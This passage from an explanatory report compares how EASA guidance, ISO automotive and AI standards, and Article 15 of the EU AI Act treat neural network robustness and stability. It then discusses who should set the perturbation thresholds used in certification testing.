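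EASA clearly distinguishes stability from determinism. It defines a deterministic system as one that produces identical outputs from identical inputs, while its definition of stability concerns inputs that differ. EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, is less clear about the distinction when it describes the joint industry group on AI standards. It attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems in general, although a frozen network on suitable hardware can be deterministic.

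For now, EASA also limits where applicants may use machine learning. It will reject components that need either of the two highest assurance levels, which apply where an error could contribute to a catastrophic or hazardous failure. It excludes networks that keep learning in service. These restrictions probably limit the harm from an unstable network more than any of the stability objectives do, because they do not depend on tests that might miss a problem.

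### Aviation rules still in progress

The Concept Paper is non-binding guidance, but EASA already applies it to individual projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that existing rules do not fully cover. Its successor, Proposed Issue 03, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous systems. EASA (2026) took comments on the proposal until August 12, 2026.

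Formal rules are at an earlier stage. On November 10, 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a first proposal of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and build the general framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation. According to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period had ended by September 10, 2026, but EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

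SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing a more detailed industry standard, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment on August 1, 2025, and slides from the two organizations that month gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025*, published in June 2026, still listed the standard as under development. EUROCAE's working group page gives June 2027 as the target for a companion document with supporting information. The draft's title calls it a "process standard", so it is likely to prescribe steps and records, and unlikely to fix one perturbation size for every aircraft.

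### Road vehicles

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers accidents that happen when nothing in the vehicle has broken. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the system can do, and a triggering condition is a circumstance that exposes that limit. In the road test by Vassilev and colleagues, the person standing in front of the stop sign was a triggering condition, and the detectors' failure to find the sign was a performance insufficiency.

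Developers have to look for such conditions and judge whether the vehicle's response would be dangerous. They then improve the system or restrict its use until the remaining risk meets criteria they have set and justified. They must also look for dangerous scenarios that nobody has thought of, for example through long test drives.

This approach starts from what the vehicle does, so it does not count harmless label flips as failures. It is less suited to instability, because a developer can list fog, low sun and partly hidden signs, but not every arrangement of pixels that lies beside a decision boundary. The flips these arrangements cause fall mostly into the search for unknown scenarios, where the evidence is a sample of drives, with the limits of any sample. ISO 21448 also leaves hardware faults to ISO 26262.

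ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI. It is a publicly available specification, a type of ISO document that may later become a full standard. It covers inadequate outputs, development mistakes and random hardware errors, so a flipped bit in a stored weight is within its scope. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component from what the vehicle must do. Robustness is one of the properties they have to consider, but the document doesn't set a perturbation size or a maximum flip rate.

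### ISO/IEC 24029 and the EU's AI Act

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers neural networks in general. Part 1 surveys ways to assess robustness, Part 2 covers formal methods, and Part 3, still a draft in 2025, covers statistical methods. The series gives more specific guidance on how to carry out a test than the other documents, but users still have to choose the perturbations and decide what result is good enough. The definitions of stability concern changes to inputs, which distinguishes stability from determinism, but they leave out changes to weights.

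"Robust" can mean different things in different documents. *Machine Learning Application Approval* (MLEAP Consortium, 2024), the final report of a research project for EASA, notes that EASA's concept of robustness includes rare conditions, unfamiliar data and adversarial cases, which other documents, such as the ISO/IEC standards, may treat differently. A supplier's claim that a network is robust under one document therefore doesn't necessarily show that it is robust under another.

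Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is law, but it is less specific than the safety standards. High-risk systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifetime. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and their providers must take measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. The Act does not define stability or determinism. "Consistently" refers to maintaining a level of performance, so repeating outputs exactly would not be enough to comply.

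The duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, in force since July 27, 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, postponed them from the original dates, which the Council of the EU gave as August 2, 2026 or August 2, 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as employment and education
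- August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products

Article 15 does not directly bind the makers of cars or aircraft from either date. Instead, the Act requires the EU to take the article into account when it writes vehicle and aviation rules. The requirement for aviation is in Article 108 of the Act, which EASA (2026) describes as an amendment to the EU's basic aviation regulation. EASA responded with NPA 2025-07.

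| Document | Perturbation size and pass mark | Test method | Changed or damaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Applicant sets both | Test cases, with formal methods suggested | Conversion and compression covered, bit flips left to other assurance |
| ISO 21448 | Developer sets acceptance criteria for the vehicle's risk | Developer chooses and justifies | Hardware faults left to ISO 26262 |
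| ISO/PAS 8800 | Developer derives them from vehicle safety | Developer chooses and justifies | Random hardware errors covered |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | User sets both | Formal, statistical and empirical methods | Not covered by the definitions of stability |
| AI Act, Article 15 | None given | None given | Faults mentioned only in general terms |

### Who should choose the threshold?

None of these documents gives a number for how large a change a network must withstand, which is reasonable because the relevant change depends on the sensor and the task. A limit of 8/255 per pixel does not apply to a network that transcribes air traffic control radio, one of the three applications in the MLEAP project. The project aimed for a word error rate of 10 percent in transcription, whatever the noise or accent, and for 95 percent accuracy in finding damage on aircraft. Even for cameras, a network could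 pass at 8/255 and still change its classification when the image shifts by one pixel. If a regulator fixed that limit, developers would probably train for it and neglect the changes that their cameras produce.

The applicant wants approval but also decides how hard the test will be. Consider three applicants with the same linear classifier, whose label can be flipped by a deliberately chosen change of just over 0.03 per input. The first searches for harmful changes of up to 0.02 and finds none. The second tries 10,000 random changes of 0.04 and sees no flips. The third searches up to 0.04 and reports a failure. The most careful applicant gets the worst result, and an assessor who sees only one report can't easily tell how the other tests would have turned out. Research gives little reason to trust developers' own tests, since AutoAttack lowered nearly all the published figures that Croce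 and Hein checked.

A regulator could set a maximum failure rate and let the applicant choose the perturbation. Aviation regulators already do this for whole systems. On large airplanes, a failure classed as "major" may happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years of continuous flight. The rate also applies to failures of a function, so nobody can convert it into a permitted number of label flips without knowing how the rest of the system responds to them.

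Fixing the procedure would be more practical. EASA's requirement that perturbations represent the operating conditions is a start. An applicant could photograph the same scenes repeatedly with the installed camera, measure how much the frames differ, and register the perturbation size before testing the network. The regulator could then specify a minimum search for harmful changes within that range and require results at several larger sizes. Applicants would still choose a size that suits their equipment, but they could no longer choose it after seeing which sizes the network passes.
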